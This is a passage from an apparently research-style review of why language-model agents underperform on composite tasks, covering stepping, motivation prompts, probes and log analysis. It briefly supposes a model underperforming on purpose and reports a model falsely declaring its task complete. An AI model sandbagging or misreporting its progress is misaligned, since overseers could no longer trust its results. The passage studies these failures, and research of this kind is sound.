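Giving the model a plan leaves it less composing to do, but often changes the results little. Shojaee and colleagues put the solution algorithm in the prompt for two of their puzzles, and the models still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. In the running-total task of Sinha and colleagues, the prompt always contains the plan. Even with one lookup and one addition per turn, the best of seven open models made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Ignorance of the method can't explain these failures, because the models had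 it, but poor joining of the steps or low effort still could.

Plans can also lower success rates. *The Default Trap* (2026) gave tool-using agents written priorities about which information to look up first. Most agents changed their first lookup to match, but the changes in their success rates ranged from −19.4 to +8.3 percentage points. In one group of tasks, a Gemini model succeeded every time without a plan and 86% or 81% of the time with one. A plan that doesn't help may just be worse than the method the model would have used without it.

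An experiment can also supply a step other than the one the models fail at. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models a list of valid moves at each turn of a board puzzle. None of them solved any puzzles. Most kept returning to earlier positions, while GPT-5-mini usually made valid moves until it ran out of turns. The models still had to choose a route to the goal, which they apparently couldn't do.

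### One step at a time

Models often do better when given each subtask separately than when given a plan. *LEAD* tested this on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two groups of pieces swap places along a line. The model wrote the whole solution at once, restarted from its latest position whenever it chose to stop, or made each move in a separate call that showed only the current position. Separate calls generally worked best. Since every prompt included the best strategy, the improvement must have come from isolating the steps.

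Even so, OpenAI's o4-mini solved only 14% of puzzles with 11 pieces on each side and none with 12. It got most moves right almost every time, but it got a few wrong more than half the time. A model given only the current position can't go back and fix an earlier mistake. Taking votes among repeated answers raised the scores to 76% and 16%. Also letting the model look eight moves ahead when its answers disagreed raised them to 100% and 56%.

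A step can be harder alone than within the task. GPT-5.2 solved some difficult moves when it reached them partway through an answer, but failed when the same moves came first. Such a model's performance may not recover when an experimenter supplies the steps, even if its effort is high and it combines moves well, because isolating the steps removes context that it was using.

Stepping can also fail for other reasons. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time. This should have removed any problem caused by the length of the full answer, but the model still failed more often as the puzzle grew and struggled at about eight disks. The researchers then had two copies of the model take turns proposing moves. These pairs did worse, starting at four disks. They don't seem to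 have given up, because they kept using large numbers of tokens, and in most runs they made only legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the solution.

It also matters whether an experimenter or a model supplies the steps. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) describes a system for operating Android phones in which separate agents plan, decide and act. Merging these roles lowered success on one set of phone tasks by 26 percentage points (95% interval roughly 17 to 36). Dividing them brought no significant gain on short, single-screen tasks. The language models wrote the plans themselves, so they could produce workable steps. Their difficulty was probably planning and acting within the same context.

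### Taking Gemini through the block tasks

Everitt and colleagues used stepping to check whether long context explained their results. They asked each Gemini model for the height of block a. When the model indicated that it was finished, they asked for the height of block b in the same conversation, and continued until it had estimated every block. Then they asked it to build either the tallest two-block tower or two towers of roughly equal height. The conversation was at least as long as in the composite task, so a model that did badly on that task only because of its length should have done just as badly here.

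The researchers measured regret, which is how far the model's result falls below the best possible one. Regret was usually lower with stepping than on the composite task, and often about what they predicted from isolated subtasks. One exception was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did worse in long conversations on the Combined task with four or more blocks. It also did worse on Information Gathering with three blocks, although those results varied a lot. Stepping didn't help Gemini 2.0 Flash on Combined with three blocks or Gemini 1.5 Pro with five, where neither model had a shortfall to begin with.

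These results support the researchers' conclusion that long context doesn't fully explain the shortfall, at least for the Gemini models. But the test can't show whether the rest comes from weak goal-directedness or poor composition, because supplying the steps would reduce a shortfall from either cause.

The composition and effort explanations both predict that stepping will produce more readings per block and better towers. On the composition explanation, stepping helps because the model no longer has to recognize that the tower calls for accurate heights, decide how accurate they should be, or keep track of several unfinished estimates, since it finishes and states each one before starting the next. On the effort explanation, stepping helps because each request covers only one block's height, so the model has no reason to rush through measuring to get to the building.

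The result does rule out one version of the composition explanation for these models. After stepping, a model still has to compare its estimates, remember which block each belongs to, and stack the right pair. Regret was often close to the prediction, which assumes the model does all this perfectly, so the models could usually turn finished estimates into a good tower. If composition was the problem, the difficulty was probably in managing the measuring rather than in using the results.

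### Handing over correct answers

Short of giving the solution, the most an experimenter can do to help is supply correct intermediate results. *STaD* (Scaffolded Task Design; An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) does this systematically with existing benchmark questions. In one question, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest for $2 each. To find what she earns, the solver has to add the eggs she uses (3 + 4 = 7), subtract that from the total (16 − 7 = 9), and multiply the result by the price (9 × $2 = $18).

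1. A strong "teacher" model, GPT-OSS-120B, splits the question into steps and answers each one.
2. It rewrites the question with the first answer filled in, then with the first two, and so on up to the second-to-last step.
3. The researchers keep a question only if the teacher can solve every version of it.
4. If the model under test fails the original question, it tries the versions with help. The least help with which it succeeds marks its "bottleneck".

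If a model fails Janet's question and still fails when told that she uses seven eggs, but succeeds when told that nine remain, its bottleneck is the subtraction.

The researchers tested six models with 2 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Granite families. The models solved 78–94% of the original questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but only 25–46% in Math-Hard and 18–46% in ToT Arithmetic, which concerns dates and times. Help raised scores on all three, most of all on the two harder sets. (A question counted as solved if the model got any of the assisted versions right, so questions with more steps gave it more chances.)

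On ToT Arithmetic, the most common bottlenecks included finding when people's schedules overlap and counting the possible meeting times. On Math-Hard, the main bottleneck was translating word problems into algebra. Models with similar scores could need quite different help. Qwen 3B and Granite 8B both solved about 32% of the ToT questions, but even with the most help, Qwen failed 23% of the questions of one common scheduling type, while Granite failed 8%.

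An and colleagues argue that many failures come from interactions between skills, and that tests of isolated skills overestimate what a model can do. But some of their data doesn't fit this argument. The table covers 61 ToT questions that require two unit conversions, two calculations with durations, and an answer in JSON, a structured data format. The second column gives the product of the model's accuracies on each of these skills, averaged over the whole benchmark.

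| Model | Product of skill scores | Lowest skill score | Solved without help | Failed with the most help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17% | 70% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 4% | 51% | 46% | 2% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 11% | 60% | 21% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 42% | 13% | 28% |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 2% | 37% | 10% | 31% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1% | 33% | 10% | 59% |

Every model scored higher on the whole questions than the product rule predicts, so by that rule there is no shortfall. These scores are below the lowest skill score, as expected if a model needs every skill. Scores between these two bounds could still reflect a composition failure, but these figures don't show one.

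The isolated scores may also be unreliable. On GSM8K, the models scored only 11–29% at extracting numbers from text, even though they solved most of the whole questions, which they could hardly do without extracting the numbers. Perhaps the isolated questions were unclear, or the grading was too strict. In the last column, where the models had the most help, the only step left was to write the answer in JSON, so Llama 3B's 59% failure rate probably reflects trouble with the format more than trouble with time.

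The best evidence comes from a control. For three models, the researchers took ToT questions that the model had failed and then solved with help, and replaced the supplied answers with blank placeholders. The steps were still visible, but the numbers were gone. The models now solved only 8–14% of the questions. This is close to giving a plan without results, and it suggests that the models seldom failed just because they didn't know which steps to take. (A placeholder in the middle of a question may also be confusing.)

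It is less clear why the numbers helped the models. Telling a model that nine eggs remain spares it the subtraction, so its performance will recover whether it is bad at subtraction, can't combine subtraction with the other steps, or doesn't subtract carefully. To isolate composition, an experimenter should give the model its own answers to the separate subtasks, including the wrong ones. Weak subskills would then lower the measured score as much as they lower the predicted score. The earlier comparisons of one call with two calls come close to this.

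### Crossing the steps with motivation

Supplying the steps can't separate the two main explanations by itself, and encouragement can't do so reliably. An experiment that combines them does better by giving the same model the same tasks under four conditions, with or without the steps and with or without extra motivation. Here are two invented sets of results for a model with a predicted score of 77%.

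| Condition | First pattern | Second pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 50% |
| Motivation only | 52% | 70% |
| Steps only | 75% | 75% |
| Both | 76% | 76% |

The first pattern favours poor composition as the explanation, because extra motivation hardly helps while the model has to work out the steps itself, and the shortfall almost disappears when the experimenter supplies them. The second favours low effort. The model makes up 20 of the 27 missing points without being given any steps, so it must already have been able to do most of the composing.

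The two patterns differ only when the model has extra motivation but no steps. Testing only the ordinary task and the version with steps would give 50% and 75% in both cases, so the stepping test on Gemini can't show which explanation is right. The last row doesn't help much either, because with steps the model is already so close to its predicted score that motivation can barely improve it.

The second pattern also implies that the repeated requests in the steps got the model to work harder. In the earlier formula, supplying the steps should repair the joining factor *j* but not the effort factor *a*. If low effort caused the whole shortfall and the steps had no effect on effort, the score with steps alone would stay at 50% instead of rising to 75%.

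The second pattern would also fit a model that combines steps incorrectly unless it checks how they fit together. The distinction matters little to a developer deciding what to fix, because more effort from the model would still raise the score.

Real results will often be messier.

| Neither | Motivation only | Steps only | Both | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 62% | 77% | Low effort and poor joining cause about equal losses |
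| 50% | 70% | 52% | 76% | Mostly low effort, which the steps did not raise |
| 50% | 52% | 58% | 76% | The model needs the steps and the motivation together |
| 50% | 51% | 53% | 54% | Neither explanation has support |

The first row is what the formula predicts if *j* and *a* are both about 0.81 and each kind of help repairs only one of them. The third could come from a model that can't combine the parts and also does each part carelessly. For such a model, extra work is wasted unless it is given the steps, and the steps help little unless it does them carefully. The last row could mean that long context is the problem, that the predicted score is wrong, that the model is underperforming on purpose, or that neither kind of help worked as intended.

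The experiment needs many runs. To tell the two main patterns apart, we would compare how much motivation helps when the steps are not supplied and when they are. In the second pattern, these gains are 20 points and 1 point, a difference of 19. The margin of error on that difference is about 18 points with 100 independent runs per condition and about 9 with 400. Using the same blocks in all four conditions should narrow the margin further.

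### Keeping the four conditions comparable

The first pattern supports the composition explanation only if the motivating message passes a manipulation check. Without one, unchanged accuracy doesn't establish that effort was unchanged, let alone at its maximum. *Artificial Effort* (2026), which lacked such a check, found that average accuracy across 23 models was 68–69% with or without a promise of money, and concluded that models are in effect always at maximum effort. Nahum and colleagues, however, made models do worse with discouraging messages.

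Some wording does change how much work models do. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) found that telling agents to think deeply raised their reasoning tokens by 1.6–2.2 times. Telling them to develop several approaches and implement the best one raised tokens by 2.4–7.4 times, but they succeeded 95.2% of the time, compared with 96.5% under the ordinary prompt. Because the agents were already succeeding almost every time, this is little evidence about tasks where models really do underperform. The second instruction also supplies a method, so it is unsuitable for the tower experiment.

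*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) has a cleaner design. The model enters a writing or translation contest in which winning would fund care at a children's hospital. The two prompts differ only in that one ends with a request for maximum effort. A tower experiment could add the same request to one of two otherwise identical prompts, then count how many readings the model takes of the blocks that are close in height.

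The steps need a similar check. A request for one block's height shouldn't add "measure carefully", since that would raise motivation in a condition meant to leave it unchanged. Even neutral requests interrupt the model and remind it that there is work to do. To measure that effect, the experimenter could send "please continue with the task" at the same points in the conditions without steps. If these messages recover most of the shortfall, the model needed reminders rather than help composing its skills.

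*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) used this kind of placebo with coding agents. It gave agents with the same spending limit either a sentence announcing the limit or a content-free sentence, and found no benefit from the announcement. Without the placebo, the effect of adding any sentence could have been mistaken for an effect of knowing the budget.

Computation is harder to equalise. A model that answers five separate requests will usually write more than one that answers a single request, and the extra tokens alone might improve its score. But if the experimenter forces every condition to use the same number of tokens, the motivating message can't work as intended, because writing more is one of the main ways a model exerts effort. It is better to give all four conditions the same token limit and record how many tokens the model uses. Comparing answers with and without the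 steps at equal token use, in a further test, would then show whether the steps help beyond the extra writing.

Total token counts can also be misleading when a run ends early. In the Tower of Hanoi experiment, a model that made a mistake in the first stage used few tokens overall, even if it had used many per request. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues therefore preferred the average number of tokens per request, which depends much less on where the run ended.

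### How close published studies come

No one appears to have published an experiment that crosses supplied steps with motivation. Of the nearest experiments, *Artificial Effort* crossed the promise of money with telling the model that it was a human participant, and *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* crossed announcing a limit with enforcing it.

*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) varied effort and instructions separately. It asked agents to fix bugs that didn't exist, so the right response was to leave the code alone. Raising GPT-5.4 mini's thinking from the lowest to the highest of four settings increased correct responses only from 62% to 66%, which is within the margin of error. Changing the instructions helped more. The paper concludes that agents need to be told that doing nothing is a valid outcome, and that telling them to think harder isn't enough. This suggests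 that the agents failed to recognise what the task required, although the task involved very little skill composition because there was no bug to fix.

Everitt and colleagues came closest to running all four conditions, though they did not set out to. They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on Information Gathering with the ordinary task, the task with encouragement, and the task split into steps. They did not test steps with encouragement, but that condition matters least for telling the two main patterns apart. With encouragement, the model still fell far below its predicted score, while splitting the task into steps generally brought the Gemini models close to theirs. These results look more like the first pattern than the second, so they favour poor composition as the explanation.

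But it's weak evidence, because no one checked whether the encouragement made the model work harder, and the model's shortfall was small to begin with. A better test would use GPT-4o on Plan and Execute, with a message already known to make that model work harder.

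## What transcripts and internal states reveal about a failure

The log of a single run can sometimes show where in a task a model went wrong, which an average score can't. It records what the model wrote before each action, the action itself, and how the environment responded. With open models, researchers can also examine the network's internal activity during the run.

### Writing that a step is needed, then skipping it

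Everitt and colleagues print part of a run in which Gemini 1.5 Pro had to measure five blocks and build two towers of roughly equal height. The model measured each block once.

| Block | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (cm) | 9.65 | 5.26 | 10.17 | 10.29 | 11.32 |

Gemini wrote that these were noisy and that it should probably take several readings of each block, but that it would proceed for now. It then built towers that were not the best possible.

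Extra readings would have been useful here. According to these figures, the best split puts d and e in one tower and the remaining three blocks in the other. But d's reading is only 0.12 cm above c's, and a single reading of such a tall block is typically off by almost 1 cm, so choosing d over c was barely better than guessing. An agent that measured efficiently would have remeasured every block except b, which was clearly the shortest.

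Not knowing how to combine the parts doesn't explain the failure well either. Gemini wrote that it needed the heights before it could build and that one reading of each block probably wasn't enough. It had just used the measuring command five times, and in the two-block task it remeasured the tallest blocks. Gemini seems to have had the ability but not fully applied it.

However, "for now" may refer to a plan to measure again later. If Gemini then lost track of that step, the error is closer to a composition failure. The sentence may also have had no effect on what Gemini did. Models learn to write reasoning that resembles their training text, and a careful person would probably write something similar at this point. The real cause, such as a trained tendency to finish quickly, may not appear in the text at all.

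A run by Gemini 1.5 Flash shows that such a sentence can be misleading. Flash had three blocks, with first readings of 6.04, 8.40 and 6.05 cm. It also wrote that it would measure each block several times, then went ahead with what it had. Anyone searching the logs for remarks like this would count both runs as low effort. But Flash's first readings were enough to identify the tallest block, which should stand alone when there are only three. Flash stacked it on another block instead, so its lower tower was 5.8 cm high when it could have been 8.7 cm. More readings probably wouldn't have helped, because the mistake was in how Flash chose the split. It never listed the three possible splits, and the log doesn't show whether it was careless or didn't realise that it should.

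In a sample run of Plan and Execute, the model had exact heights and chose the right split, with block a alone and b and c together. The environment then made it pick up b by mistake. The model put b down, picked up a, and stacked a on c. Its shorter tower was 5.1 cm high instead of 8.9 cm. The final score could also have come from a careless choice of split, but in the log, the model chose correctly and lost track of its choice within four actions. Later, when the environment inserted an encyclopedia passage about language models, the model praised the explanation and declared its task complete.

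These are individual examples, so they don't show how common each kind of failure is. Estimating that would require classifying a large random sample of logs without knowing the models' scores.

### The right calculation and the wrong button

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model fails to act on its own reasoning. They used a game in which each of several buttons gives a random reward around an unknown average. The player has 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible, so it has to balance trying new buttons against pressing the best ones found so far.

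A standard strategy, upper confidence bound (UCB), gives each button a value equal to its average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks with every press of that button. In one example, a button that has averaged 1.13 over three presses gets 1.13 + √(1/3), or 1.71. One that has averaged 0.54 over four presses gets 0.54 + √(1/4), or 1.04. The player tries every button once, then always presses the one with the highest value.

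The researchers asked Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model, to write out this strategy, calculate the values and act on them in 64 games. In 87% of cases, its calculations put the correct button on top. Yet even when the calculation was correct, it pressed that button only 21% of the time. It pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives this second figure as 64%.)

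Schmied and colleagues call this a "knowing-doing gap". The model clearly fails to apply what it has worked out, but low effort is a weak explanation. Pressing a new button takes no more work than pressing a familiar one, and the model had already done the tedious arithmetic. A bias towards actions that have been rewarded so far fits the pattern better.

Composition could also explain part of the gap. The researchers extracted the values from the model's text and checked for themselves which was highest. The model may have calculated every value correctly but failed to use them to choose, because it didn't compare them properly. Checking whether it named the right button before pressing another would help distinguish this from a failure to act on a correct comparison.

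When the researchers made the model try every button at the start, it did almost as well as UCB. It could therefore choose fairly well among buttons it had tried, and its main problem was that it didn't try new ones. Making it try every button is similar to supplying a step in the block tasks.

In another test, the researchers trained Gemma on a UCB player's choices, without any written reasoning, and it did about as well as UCB. That a model can choose well without writing any reasoning, and can also choose badly after reasoning correctly in writing, is another reason not to assume that the text before an action explains it.

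A model that repeats an action could look persistent in a log when it is only copying its earlier actions. When one button appeared many times in the history, the smallest Gemma model, with 2 billion parameters, chose it again 96% of the time, even if its rewards were low. The 27-billion-parameter model mostly avoided this problem. All these models are small and old by current standards, so the percentages may not apply to newer ones.

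### Mistakes that fit a mistaken belief

An agent can also make a bad move because it is wrong about its situation. If it believes the goal is to its left when the goal is to its right, moving left is a sensible choice. Arghal and colleagues looked for such mistakes by examining the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through their grids.

The agent succeeded every time on the key-and-door task and showed little sign of poor composition. Its moves were optimal 98.6% of the time on the way to the key and 99.2% of the time in each of the two later stages, so combining the stages barely hurt its performance. But it could read in the prompt that it had to fetch the key before opening the door, so it didn't need to work out the order.

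Useless keys distracted the agent both in the grids without a door and in grids the researchers built with two equally short routes to the goal, one of which passed a useless key. In the two-route grids, the agent collected the key in 67% of runs and reached the goal in 71%, compared with 76% in matching grids without a key. The researchers suspect that the agent had learned from games to associate keys with progress. Detours to a useless key are lapses in pursuing the stated goal, although they don't suggest low effort.

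To find out how the agent represented the grid, the researchers used a probe, a small classifier trained to recover information from a network's internal activity. They recorded the agent's activity after it had read the grid but before it started reasoning. The probe used this recording to predict whether each square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space.

The probe produced blurry maps, with about 70% of squares identified correctly. Its predicted positions for the agent and the goal were less than two squares off on average, but it was worse at locating walls. For each map, the researchers calculated the best moves and compared them with the agent's actual moves.

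On average across grid sizes, 58% of the agent's mistakes would have been optimal moves on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that a substantial share of its failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than weak goal-directedness. In grids with few walls, only 5.5% of moves were mistakes, and 88% of those mistakes would have been optimal on the decoded map. In the densest mazes, a third of moves were mistakes, but only 37% of those mistakes would have been optimal on the map, perhaps because the probe often missed walls.

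The 58% also needs a baseline. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal, so even a random map would make some mistakes look sensible. A fair comparison would use maps with the same amount of error but no connection to the agent's activity. The researchers also allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, which made more of the moves fit. But some increase would occur whatever the agent believed, because more possible positions make more moves count as optimal.

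### What a probe can establish

A successful probe shows that information is present in the network's activity, but not that the network uses it to choose an action.

In this experiment, the real grid predicted the agent's behaviour better than the decoded maps did. About 87% of the agent's moves were optimal on the real grid, compared with 82.5% on the decoded one. When a move looked wrong on the decoded map, it was right on the real grid 61–87% of the time, depending on grid size. In many of those cases, the probe had probably misread what the agent believed.

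The researchers also patched in activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Changing a single layer never altered the agent's move in 456 runs, but changing every layer at once could. The relevant information therefore seems to be spread across the network, and the layer they probed doesn't control the choice alone.

The probe read the agent's activity before it reasoned. The agent could look at the grid again while reasoning, so it may have later corrected the imprecise map that the probe found. After reasoning, the map was harder to decode (accuracy fell from about 75% to 60%), while the next move was easier to predict (accuracy rose from 42% to 66%).

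An agent can be genuinely mistaken and still have made little effort, because it may have been too careless to check its beliefs. Gemini may have chosen the best towers according to its readings, but those readings were poor because it measured each block only once. The researchers ran GPT-OSS-20B at its low reasoning setting because it otherwise often failed to finish reasoning about large, dense grids. More reasoning might have corrected some of its mistakes.

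GPT-OSS-20B backtracked needlessly in the partly hidden grids even at a high reasoning setting. Its written reasoning, like that of the frontier model GPT-5.1-Thinking, was mostly about the next move and rarely about earlier ones. This looks more like a failure to combine past observations with the current decision than a lack of effort, though the researchers suspect the models lacked training on similar problems.

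### One bad value in a long task

In *SkillCraft*, Chen, Gai and colleagues (2026) followed errors through longer tasks. Their agents used tools to collect and process information, and could save a successful sequence of tool calls as a small program for reuse.

An agent asked to compile an encyclopedia of dog breeds wrote one program to fetch each breed's profile, a second to analyse it, and a third to compile the results. For a rare breed, the first program returned a profile with no temperament description. The second program tried to split the missing text into words and crashed, which made the third fail as well.

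The second program crashed because the first had left a field empty. The first program ran without an error, so counting successful calls would have missed the empty field. The agents' automatic check on new programs was also too lenient to catch it reliably. One rule rejected a program if more than half its output fields were empty or zero, so a profile with one missing field could pass.

This failure involves both composition and error propagation. The agent joined the programs badly, because the second relied on the first always returning a temperament. The failure then spread automatically. If the agent had read each profile before continuing, it might have noticed the empty field.

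Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 completed 90% of tasks when saved programs could use only basic tools, but 79% when they could also call one another. Claude 4.5 Sonnet completed 96% in both cases. When programs could call one another, individual programs often had success rates of 95–99%. GPT-5.2's task completion rate could still be lower because small failure rates compound when a task depends on several programs.

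In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) reviewed 27 papers on AI agents, using the published figures, and concluded that being good at subskills doesn't reliably lead to success on whole tasks. Agents often fail even though they make most of their tool calls correctly. Errors compound here too, so this is weak evidence of poor composition unless whole tasks fail more often than the errors on separate calls predict.

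Albayaydh and colleagues also report that once an agent has accepted a wrong intermediate result, it often fails to notice and undo it, so later steps build on the mistake. They report that agents in long web tasks failed mainly because they lost track of the original objective and got stuck in loops, rather than because they couldn't find information.

### Signs to look for in a log

An examiner can test a suspected cause by changing one part of a log and letting the model continue from there. For Gemini, the examiner could add more readings of the four tall blocks. If Gemini then built the best towers, it probably failed originally because it measured too little. Flash would probably still choose the wrong split even with extra readings. Each change needs several runs because a model may act differently from the same starting point.

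| Sign in the log | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes that a step is needed, can do it, and skips it | Low effort | Add the missing result and continue |
| The model stops although the remaining steps repeat what it has just done | Low effort, or an expectation of failure | Remove the obstacle it mentions and continue |
| The model chooses one target and builds another | Failed composition | Restate its target before each action |
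| The inputs are good enough, but the model combines them wrongly | Failed composition | Supply exact inputs and see whether the mistake remains |
| An early value is wrong or missing, and later steps would be right if it were correct | An error carried forward | Correct the value and continue |
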